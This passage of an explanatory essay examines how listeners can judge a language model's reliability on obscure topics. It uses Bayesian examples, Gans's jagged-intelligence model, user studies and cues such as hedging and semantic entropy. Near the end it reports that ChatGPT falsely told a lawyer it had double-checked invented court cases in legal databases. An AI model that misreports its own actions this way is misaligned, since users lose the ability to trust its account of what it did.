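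The answer to a single question on a rare topic can greatly change the probability of U. A wrong answer has a 5% probability if U is true and a 60% probability if J is true, so it lowers the probability of U from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. A right answer has a 95% probability if U is true and a 40% probability if J is true, so it raises the probability of U to about 70%.

| What the listener has observed | Probability of U | Expected accuracy on rare topics |
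|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 67.5% |
| Twenty right answers on common topics | 50% | 67.5% |
| One wrong answer on a rare topic | 8% | 44% |
| One right answer on a rare topic | 70% | 79% |
| Three right answers on rare topics | 93% | 91% |

A wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one. It is twelve times as likely under J as under U, while a right answer is only about 2.4 times as likely under U as under J. It takes about three right answers on rare topics to offset one wrong one.

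Equal starting probabilities are generous to the model. A listener who has seen the evidence that accuracy falls on rare topics might give J a probability of 90%. She would at first expect 45.5% of the model's answers on rare topics to be right, and three right answers there would raise that only to about 73%. U is still possible, though, because it concerns only the answers a model gives. A model that knew little about surveyors could fit U by declining most questions about them.

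### When accuracy on different topics is correlated

The twenty right answers were useless because U and J imply the same accuracy on common topics. Real models also differ in accuracy on common topics, and a model that does badly on them will probably do badly on rare ones. To allow for this, we can add a third hypothesis, W (weak), under which 60% of the model's answers on common topics are true and 20% of its answers on rare topics are.

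If all three hypotheses are equally likely at first, expected accuracy on rare topics is about 52%. The record on common topics now matters, because a weak model would probably have made some mistakes. Five right answers on common topics raise the expectation to about 65%, and twenty raise it to 67.5%. By then the listener has practically ruled out W, but no number of common questions can distinguish U from J. Her expectation therefore stays at 67.5%, even though accuracy on common topics and accuracy on rare topics have a fairly strong correlation, about 0.7, across the three hypotheses.

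Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that AI models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. He used a method from the study of human intelligence, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Every pair among eight benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.82. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. People who do well on one cognitive test also tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores.

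These figures probably overstate what a user can infer about current models. Krakauer notes that early models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which produces strong correlations by itself. When he analysed each period separately on four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to show that the factor has weakened.

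Other studies suggest that a record carries over better between similar tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involved recalling details from structured lists, but 0.11 between a sports task and a puzzle called Web of Lies. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found correlations between cognitive functions ranging from −0.70 to 0.91, so models that were better at one function were sometimes worse at another.

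These studies compared different kinds of task, not common and rare topics. Even if they had compared topics, a correlation would show only that models that do better on one tend to do better on the other, not that any model is equally good at both. Suppose three models score 85%, 90% and 95% on common topics, and 30%, 35% and 40% on rare ones. The correlation is perfect, but someone who trusted the best model about surveyors because of its 95% would still get a false answer 60% of the time. A record on common topics can therefore help a listener choose between models without giving her a good reason to believe the chosen one about the surveyor.

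### A bridge with uneven spans

Dividing topics into common and rare is crude, since reliability can vary within each group. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) lets reliability vary from task to task and asks when someone should rely on a system that is very good at some tasks and confidently wrong on others that look similar.

He compares the system to a bridge. The pylons are "knowledge points", the tasks for which the system has the right answer. Between them it has to work out an answer from the nearest ones, and the planks sag more in the middle of a long span. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is

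0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If she can cross safely only when the average she experiences is below 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though an engineer who averaged the spans would approve it.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the right answer to each is a number. As you move along the line, the right answer wanders up and down at random, in a pattern called Brownian motion. Answers to neighbouring tasks are therefore similar, and they can drift further apart as the distance grows. For a task that is a distance *d* into a gap of length *X*, the system's expected squared error is

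*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*

This is zero at each knowledge point and reaches its maximum, *X*/4, in the middle of the gap. Its average over the gap is *X*/6.

A perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, and not using the system is worth 0. An answer with expected squared error *e* is worth 1 − *e*/*q*, where *q* is the largest expected squared error at which the system is still worth using. The value of *q* is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and low when a lot is at stake.

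A blind user knows how reliable the system is on average but not how reliable it is on the task at hand. She should rely on it only if the average error she will meet is at most *q*. In the bridge example, that error is 6.8/6, or about 1.13, so she should not rely on the system if *q* is 1. If she used the plain average of 5 metres, she would get an error of 5/6, or about 0.83, and wrongly rely on it.

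Gans then supposes that knowledge points fall at random, with an average of *λ* per unit of distance. The average gap is 1/*λ*, but the average gap that a user meets is twice as long, because a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap. The average error is 1/(3*λ*), so a blind user should rely on the system only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*)

Adding knowledge points to the system raises *λ*. Doubling the number of pylons could shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which would reduce the average span the walker experiences to 3.4 metres. That passes the 6-metre test, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans suggests that this helps explain why models keep making surprising mistakes even as their average scores improve.

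### What seeing the gaps is worth

Suppose the user can see where the pylons are. Gans's simplest advice is to cross the 2-metre spans and avoid the 8-metre ones. With *q* at 1, a user who couldn't see the pylons and relied on the whole bridge would lose about 0.13 per task on average. A user who relied only on the short spans would gain about 0.13, counting the tasks she skips as zero. She can do better by also using the 1.17 metres at each end of a long span, where the error is still below *q*. She would then rely on the system for 43% of tasks and gain about 0.24 per task.

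In Gans's model, knowing how reliable an AI system is on each task always has some value, because even a poor system does some tasks well. This information is most valuable when the system is poor compared with what the user needs, and becomes less valuable as the system improves. With randomly placed knowledge points, the information is worth about a third as much as a perfect answer when a user without it would just break even by relying on the system.

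This also affects who gains when a model gets slightly better. If the model is still below the threshold, a user who can't tell which tasks it does well still won't use it and so gains nothing, but a user who can tell gains immediately. Recognising that the Lisbon earthquake is a common topic is a rough version of this ability. It lets a listener use a model that she would have to reject if she had to believe all of its answers or none.

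### Learning the map

Users can't normally see the gaps, so Gans considers how they might learn where a system is reliable by checking its answers. He assumes that each check gives a noisy measurement of the system's error on one task, and that the user expects similar tasks to have similar errors. In this model, a system's track record on some tasks is therefore evidence about its reliability on other tasks only if they are similar.

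Suppose she always checks the task she is least sure about. Gans proves that, after an initial phase, her greatest remaining uncertainty about any task is at most roughly

4*nγ*/*t*

where *t* is the number of checks, *n* is the amount of noise in each one, and *γ* is the most information that *t* checks could provide about the whole map. On a complicated map *γ* keeps growing almost as fast as *t*, so the limit falls slowly. For one rough kind of map, Gans's formulas imply that halving the limit takes about four times as many checks if tasks vary in only one way, but about 2,000 times as many if they vary in ten. A lawyer who always asks for the same kind of contract summary might learn the relevant part of the map fairly quickly. Someone who asks about anything that comes to mind probably won't.

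The theorem sets a maximum on how much uncertainty can remain, so it guarantees a minimum rate of learning. Gans calls this result "a speed limit on mastery", but a user might learn faster than that minimum, especially if she has a good theory of where the gaps are, such as that they lie in topics with little training text.

Gans's other result about learning, which he calls the abstention trap, is more worrying. A cautious user relies on the system only for tasks where she thinks it is safe, and may check its answers only there. If so, she won't notice when a new version improves on tasks far from those. A genealogist who stopped asking about surveyors after several bad answers might never discover that a later model gets them right. A user can escape the trap by occasionally testing the model on a question outside her usual range.

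### Which assumptions carry the results

The inspection paradox doesn't depend on Brownian motion or randomly placed knowledge points. Whatever the pattern of gaps, the experienced average is the plain average multiplied by

1 + (*s*/*m*)²

where *m* is the average gap and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the gaps vary. On the bridge *m* is 5 and *s* is 3, so the multiplier is 1.36 and the result is again 6.8. Random placement makes *s* equal to *m*, which is why the experienced gap is then exactly twice the average. If some gaps are long enough, the experienced average can even be infinite.

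The result depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line, which is doubtful for factual questions because people ask about famous things more often than obscure ones. If the walker spent 80% of her time on the short spans, the average span she experienced would be 3.2 metres, and the plain average would make the bridge look worse than it was for her. So we can't say in general whether users meet more errors than an average suggests. Genealogists probably do, because they often ask about obscure people, but schoolchildren probably don't.

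The exact threshold of 1/(3*λ*) depends on the further assumptions of random placement, Brownian motion and a loss proportional to the squared error. If large mistakes are disproportionately harmful, two systems with the same average error are no longer equally good. Gans shows that users with a lot at stake may do better with a system that is worse on average but more even.

Seeing local reliability is valuable under much weaker conditions. Reliability has to vary enough that the user would rely on the system for some tasks and not for others, and she has to be free to decline. But Gans's figures assume that she sees local reliability perfectly. She would gain less from rough signals and nothing from useless ones.

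The abstention trap relies on the assumption that experience with one task gives no information about tasks beyond a certain distance. Without that assumption, if the genealogist noticed that a new model was better at famous people, she might suspect that it was better at surveyors too. Gans also assumes that a new version is never worse at anything, but real updates sometimes make a model worse at some tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, answered fewer AA-Omniscience questions correctly than its predecessor. A cautious user therefore has to recheck the tasks she thought were safe as well as the ones she avoids.

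For factual questions, the most doubtful assumption is that the right answer changes gradually between knowledge points. This may suit a task such as estimating the price of a house, where similar houses are a good guide. It doesn't suit arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help an AI work out another's, so its reliability drops abruptly outside the knowledge points instead of declining gradually.

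## How do people actually generalise from what an AI gets right?

When people see a model get something right or wrong, most form an impression of what else it can do rather than calculating a Bayesian estimate of its reliability. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern behind these impressions the human generalisation function. The function describes how confident a person is, after seeing a model's answer to one question, that the same model would answer another correctly.

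To measure how people generalise, the researchers used 16,347 questions from two standard AI benchmarks. The questions covered 79 tasks, ranging from law and college chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

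For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a TV sitcom, for example, was unlikely to affect anyone's confidence about arithmetic. The researchers wanted to study the cases where people do generalise, so they trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds and showed those more often. The resulting dataset therefore overstates how readily people normally generalise.

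BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted people's reactions better than the other programs did. Over 10,000 random pairs, it predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer but only 32% of the time after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. If a model got a basic question about colour wrong, people were likely to lose confidence in it on a complex chemistry question, but a right answer about colour would hardly change their minds.

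Reacting more strongly to errors than to right answers can be rational, because someone who expects a right answer learns more from a wrong one. In the earlier example with U and J, it took about three right answers to offset one wrong answer.

### When a better model misleads people more

Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can give worse results if people misjudge where it is capable. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits will ask it only arithmetic questions and always get right answers. If the user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

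To test for this, they scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the person's confidence that it will. The score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

A prediction earns credit for confidence when the model is right and for doubt when the model is wrong. *α* sets how much the model's wrong answers count. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% for an *α* of 1 and 99% for an *α* of 99. The researchers added up the scores and divided the sum by the highest total possible for that model. Here are the results for four of the eight models.

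| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

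The reversal is much less dramatic than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, right answers hardly affect the score, so it is roughly the average doubt people had about the model's wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given its wrong answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. For Alpaca, a far weaker model, the figure was only one or two percentage points lower. Each score is an estimate from 500 sampled pairs, so chance could explain some of that gap. Dividing by each model's own maximum also means that GPT-4 gets almost no credit at this threshold for making fewer mistakes. The result shows that people were bad at spotting where any of these models would fail, not that a cautious user would run into more errors with GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

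The beliefs in this test were also partly artificial, because the researchers filled in a typical belief based on BERT's prediction of whether a person would change their mind. The models are old, and people have since had years to learn what chatbots get wrong.

A smaller test used real answers from people and models to high school chemistry and logic questions. Participants knew the answers came from both humans and AI, but not who had given each one. Their predictions were more accurate for the humans. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a human had given it. So the habits people use to judge one another seem to work less well on AI.

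### Hard for people, hard for AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people generalise from an AI's performance by assuming that whatever is difficult for a human is also difficult for an AI. A person who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics in general, and one who solves a very hard problem can probably solve easier ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call applying this reasoning to AI "human projection".

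In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82% of 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. Its accuracy had practically no relation to how difficult the problems were for people, measured by the share of adults who got each one wrong. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

People expected ChatGPT to do much better on easy problems than on hard ones. The 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them more than seeing it fail a hard one, but this difference was smaller.

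Someone who thinks of an AI as having a single level of ability will tend to use it for everything or nothing. In one experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. On one set of problems, humans got 78% right and the AI 66%. On a harder set, humans got 23% right and the AI still got 66%. It was best to use humans for the first set and the AI for the second, but after 60 rounds of practice, 34% of participants chose the AI for both.

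In that version, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% chose it for both sets, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a chatbot's humanlike manner encourages people to judge its abilities as they would a person's.

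Projection can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a human might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is equally useless but much stranger. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake trusted Dewey less, and 39% of them asked for a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but the parents had seen only its failures.

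A newer experiment suggests that projection may affect what people believe about an AI more than whether they use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants relied on an AI less after seeing more errors, but whether those errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to their reliance. Difficulty did affect how well they expected the AI to perform. An exploratory analysis found this effect mainly among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, which would make sense if familiarity weakens projection.

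Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reduce every kind of projection, though. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. Participants tended to predict the choices they would have made themselves, and experienced users did so about as much as anyone else. These problems have no correct answer, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge an AI's knowledge.

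### Expecting one general intelligence

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether people expect an AI that does well on one topic to do well on others. In January 2023 they gave 203 participants sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants guessed their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of participants then saw both real scores.

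Participants who never saw the real scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and a human partner to beat them by less than one. Those who saw the scores still expected an AI's abilities in the four subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's. They noticed some strengths and weaknesses, but not enough. When a weak AI did worse than expected in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. By the end, their estimates still hadn't reached the AI's true scores.

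Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, because the human and AI partners' real abilities were about equally correlated across subjects. But the researchers had arranged this by choosing a language model separately for each subject so that its accuracy would match a person's. The participants' assumption was therefore wrong for these AI partners but may be right for real ones. In Krakauer's analysis of benchmarks, one general factor accounted for more of the variation among AI models than it typically does among people.

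### What people carry from one task to the next

Chatbots let people move between different kinds of task in the same conversation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studies what happens to people's expectations when they do. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks, in random order. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

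Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200 rounds. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If one participant's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher than another's, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method.

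Some of this could reflect personality, because people who generally trust machines will tend to give high estimates both before and after changing tasks, even if they learn nothing from the first. The lower figure comes from a model that allows for each person's general optimism, which is one reason to prefer it. Some evidence suggests that the experience itself also mattered. The AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's first estimates for the next, but only when the researchers left the earlier estimates out of the analysis. We would expect this if accuracy affects later expectations by changing what people believe.

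Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer. Among participants with the same belief about the AI, those who were confident in themselves were less likely to let it answer.

### Half a step, or no step at all

Participants also learned slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues compared participants' estimates with a Bayesian rule that treats a starting belief as an imaginary track record. Suppose someone starts out thinking the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 10 answers, 7 of them right. After one wrong answer, the record is 7 out of 11, so the estimate should fall to about 64%. The researchers measured how firmly each participant held a belief by asking in advance what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

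On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in August in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the participant's estimate didn't change at all in 67% of rounds, so the average doesn't mean that everyone took half steps. Among the estimates that did change, the average response was about 95% of what the rule required.

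Picking out only the estimates that moved is bound to make people look more responsive, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are nearly perfect Bayesians whenever they pay attention. An unchanged estimate may also hide a small change of mind, because someone who goes from 70% to 68% might not bother to move the slider. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data whether people who left an estimate unchanged were being stubborn or just rounding.

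In the reanalysis, participants were more likely to change their estimate when a result was further from what they expected. They were also more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one, even when the wrong answer was no more surprising. That fits the stronger reaction to errors in Vafa and colleagues' survey. A few participants never changed an estimate within a task. By the end of a task, their estimates were on average about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else. Some of them had presumably stopped bothering with the slider, but anyone who believed those estimates would have taken a badly outdated impression into the next task.

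### Is it irrational to carry a belief over?

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, so they count any carryover as irrational. This standard is too strict because it assumes that an AI's accuracy at one task, such as grammar, is unrelated to its accuracy at another, such as planning a trip. If the two are correlated, as the previous section explained, a good record on one is evidence about the other, and a participant who reset completely would be ignoring that evidence.

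How much people should carry over from one task to another depends on how strongly accuracy on the two tasks is correlated. If accuracy varies about equally on both, the best straight-line forecast carries over a share of any difference equal to the correlation, so 30 to 40% would be about right for a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. In the studies of real models described earlier, the average correlations between tasks were higher, at 0.64 and 0.82, though some pairs of tasks had almost none. By that standard, the participants may have carried over too little. But those averages probably overstate how much someone should infer about a current assistant, and they don't cover these three tasks.

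In the experiment, carrying beliefs over from one task to the next was misleading. Every participant had the 30%, 60% and 90% tasks once each, so the AI was always less accurate on the task after the 90% one. Across the possible orders, accuracy on one task had a correlation of −0.5 with accuracy on the next. A participant who knew this should have expected accuracy to fall after a good task. But the researchers hadn't told participants, and nothing in their experience of real assistants would have suggested it, so they could reason well from what they knew and still get the wrong answer.

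People often generalise wrongly from what an AI gets right. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants saw enough results to learn that the AI was equally good at easy and hard problems, but many still treated it as either better or worse than a human at everything. Skilled professionals make similar mistakes. Gans cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

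### What the experiments leave out

These experiments compared subjects, kinds of task and levels of difficulty, but none compared common and rare topics within a subject. So we can't use them to predict how much someone's confidence in a model's answer about the surveyor will rise after the model answers correctly about the Lisbon earthquake.

Human projection could help or hurt here. If people judge difficulty by how few humans know the answer, the surveyor's birth year is extremely hard, and they may rightly doubt the model. But most people can't explain the Krebs cycle either, and a model can. Someone who hears it explained well may take that as a sign of great ability and then believe the model about the surveyor. They would be giving the model too much credit for knowing a common topic because they mistook it for a hard one.

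Feedback is another important difference. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every round, and Kelly and colleagues showed most of theirs the correct answers after every set. A genealogist may never find out whether the surveyor was born in 1821. If she notices errors mostly on common topics, where the model makes few, she will overestimate its reliability, even if she reacts strongly to the errors she sees.

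Making models seem more sensible could add to this problem. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025), Raux suggested that developers might train models to avoid the mistakes that most damage trust, instead of only maximising average answer quality. That could stop people from abandoning a good chatbot over one odd reply. But if a developer removed the silly mistakes without improving accuracy on rare topics, users would probably trust the model more about surveyors even though it was no more likely to be right about them.

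A direct test could use questions that equally few participants can answer, half on heavily documented topics and half on obscure ones. The researchers would reveal the correct answers only for the documented half, then ask participants how much they believed the AI's answers to the obscure half.

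## Can a listener tell from the answer itself whether to believe it?

A genealogist who asks a model when a surveyor was born may never find out whether its answer, 1821, is correct. She can still consider how well the answer is written, how detailed it is and how sure it sounds. She can also ask again and see whether the answer changes. People often judge one another by cues like these, but the same cues may not work on a model.

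### What makes a cue useful

A cue supports an answer only if true answers have it more often than false ones do. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that a true answer has the cue divided by the probability that a false answer has it. A ratio of 1 means the cue gives no information. After a listener notices the cue, the odds that the answer is true equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

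Suppose 40% of a model's answers on a rare topic are true, and the model hedges, with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", on 60% of its false answers and 10% of its true ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 360 of the 400 true ones and 240 of the 600 false ones have no hedge, so an unhedged answer is true 60% of the time. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio for an unhedged answer is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the odds that the answer is true from 2 to 3 to 3 to 2.

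This model is 2.25 times as likely to leave a true answer unhedged as a false one. That is fairly good hedging, but on a rare topic where only 40% of its answers are true, its unhedged answers are still wrong 40% of the time. On a common topic where 95% of its answers are true, the same ratio would make about 98% of its unhedged answers true. To be 90% confident in an answer on the rare topic, the listener would need a cue that is 13.5 times as likely to come with a true answer as a false one. Two independent cues with a ratio of 2.25 each would together raise 40% to 77%, but a model's style, detail and tone all come from the same process, so they are unlikely to be independent.

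A cue can also seem useful only because it depends on the topic. Suppose half of a model's answers are on common topics, where 95% are true, and half are on rare topics, where 40% are true. The model adds an anecdote to 90% of its answers on common topics and 20% of those on rare topics, regardless of whether the answer is true. Over all its answers, an anecdote is about 2.7 times as likely to appear in a true answer as in a false one. Within each kind of topic, it is equally likely to appear in either, so an anecdote about the surveyor doesn't help someone who already knows he is obscure judge whether the answer is true.

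Researchers often report a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher on a cue than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The hedging in the example has an AUC of 0.75.

### Expert style

Magnus explains why a person's writing style is a reasonable cue to their expertise. Students of physics learn to write like physicists while they learn physics, so someone who writes that way probably knows some physics. Harry Collins and Robert Evans call fluency in the language of a field "interactional expertise". A few people pick up the language without understanding the subject, but the two go together often enough for style to count as evidence.

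Magnus thinks chatbots break the link between sounding like an expert and being right, because training on experts' writing teaches a model to write like an expert whether or not what it writes is true. If nearly all of its answers have an expert style, that style is about as likely in a false answer as in a true one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Magnus also argues that a chatbot models only discourse, not the world, but the argument about style doesn't need that claim, because uneven reliability is enough.

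### Length and detail

Longer answers are more persuasive, even when the extra length is unrelated to accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

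In one experiment, researchers varied the length of the explanation that came with an answer. Some participants saw a long explanation, typically about 60 to 120 words, and others saw a short one or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrase).

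Because the researchers controlled the length, the experiment shows that people respond to length even when length has a ratio of 1. It doesn't show whether models write more when they are right. The difference may be small, since GPT-5's less accurate descriptions of obscure rivers were almost as detailed as its descriptions of famous ones.

Specific details can make an answer less likely to be entirely true. If each of ten details has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested a family of Polish language models and found that the small ones often identified a famous athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A listener should therefore judge each claim separately and not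 believe one just because it appears next to a familiar fact.

Changing the style of an explanation doesn't seem to help people judge it either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a model's help were on average more than 60% confident even when their judgements were wrong.

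### Implausible answers

When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, one reply listed its namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can spot the error without knowing the thesis, because Rudner and Douglas are in its name. Magnus concludes that implausible content can discredit a chatbot's answer but plausible content can't support it, because a chatbot's speculation comes without any warning.

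If an absurd claim is evidence against an answer, the absence of one must be some evidence for it, but usually very little. Suppose 5% of false answers contain an absurd claim and no true ones do. A true answer is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as a false one to look sensible. If an answer had a 40% chance of being true, finding that it looks sensible raises that chance to 41%.

Plausibility also depends on what the listener already knows, so it helps least on rare topics. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, give two examples of false answers: that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars* and that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. Most people would catch the *Star Wars* mistake, but fewer would remember that John le Carré wrote the novel. The genealogist knows that the surveyor worked in the mid-nineteenth century, so she would notice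 if the model said he was born in 1921 but would have no reason to question 1831.

### Hedges and stated confidence

Magnus is equally sceptical of hedges. He writes that a chatbot's expressions of timidity or confidence are "just parameters in its operation, set independently of the claims made". If so, a hedge would have a ratio of 1.

Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models have useful information about their own accuracy but that their wording conveys little of it. The probabilities that the models computed for their answers separated right from wrong with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's computed probability. A hedge can therefore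 be informative if it reflects that probability.

Hedges help a listener only if the model uses them. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers from four Bielik models to questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Two-thirds of the answers concerned people who were obscure or didn't exist, yet the models refused to answer only twice and hedged only once. When one of these models doesn't hedge, that is practically no evidence that its answer is true.

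These models are small, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and some leading models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, abstain far more often. The same cue can therefore be valuable with one model and useless with another, so the listener has to know which kind she is using.

Asking an AI to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't necessarily help. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o to do this on three sets of questions. Its stated confidence averaged about 92% on each set, but it got 94% of the trivia questions right, 73% of the science questions and only 24% of the maths problems. Its stated confidence therefore wouldn't have helped a user judge which of these subjects it was good at. These averages don't show whether, within each set, it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and GPT-4o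 is now an old model.

Misleading information can also raise a model's stated confidence. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 false evidence about the maths problems, its stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Someone who pastes an unreliable family history into a chat and asks about the surveyor might get a more confident answer even if the history is wrong.

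### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing may guess differently next time. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. A program asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and groups the answers by meaning. "He was born in 1821" and "1821" go in the same group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

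−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

The entropy of a set of answers is zero if they all agree. Ten answers that all differ give 2.3, and a split of eight and two gives 0.5. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. A listener can do a rough version of this check by asking the same question in several new conversations and comparing the answers.

Asking the same chatbot several times can help a listener detect some errors, so Magnus's view that it is little better than asking once is too pessimistic for those errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, separated right answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. But when a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra samples, the AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than chance overall.

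The method was bound to do badly on errors that the researchers had selected for their consistency, so it matters more how common such errors are. In the Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues tested, errors that varied became much less frequent as the models got larger, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Asking again therefore exposes a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

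Asking a model whether it is sure is an unreliable test of its answer. Magnus recalls two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not do. A model may also abandon a true answer when asked to reconsider. In one test by Huang and colleagues, asking a model to review its answers removed 4.9% of its confident errors but also 18.6% of its correct answers. Another model kept only 1.9% of its correct answers.

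### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

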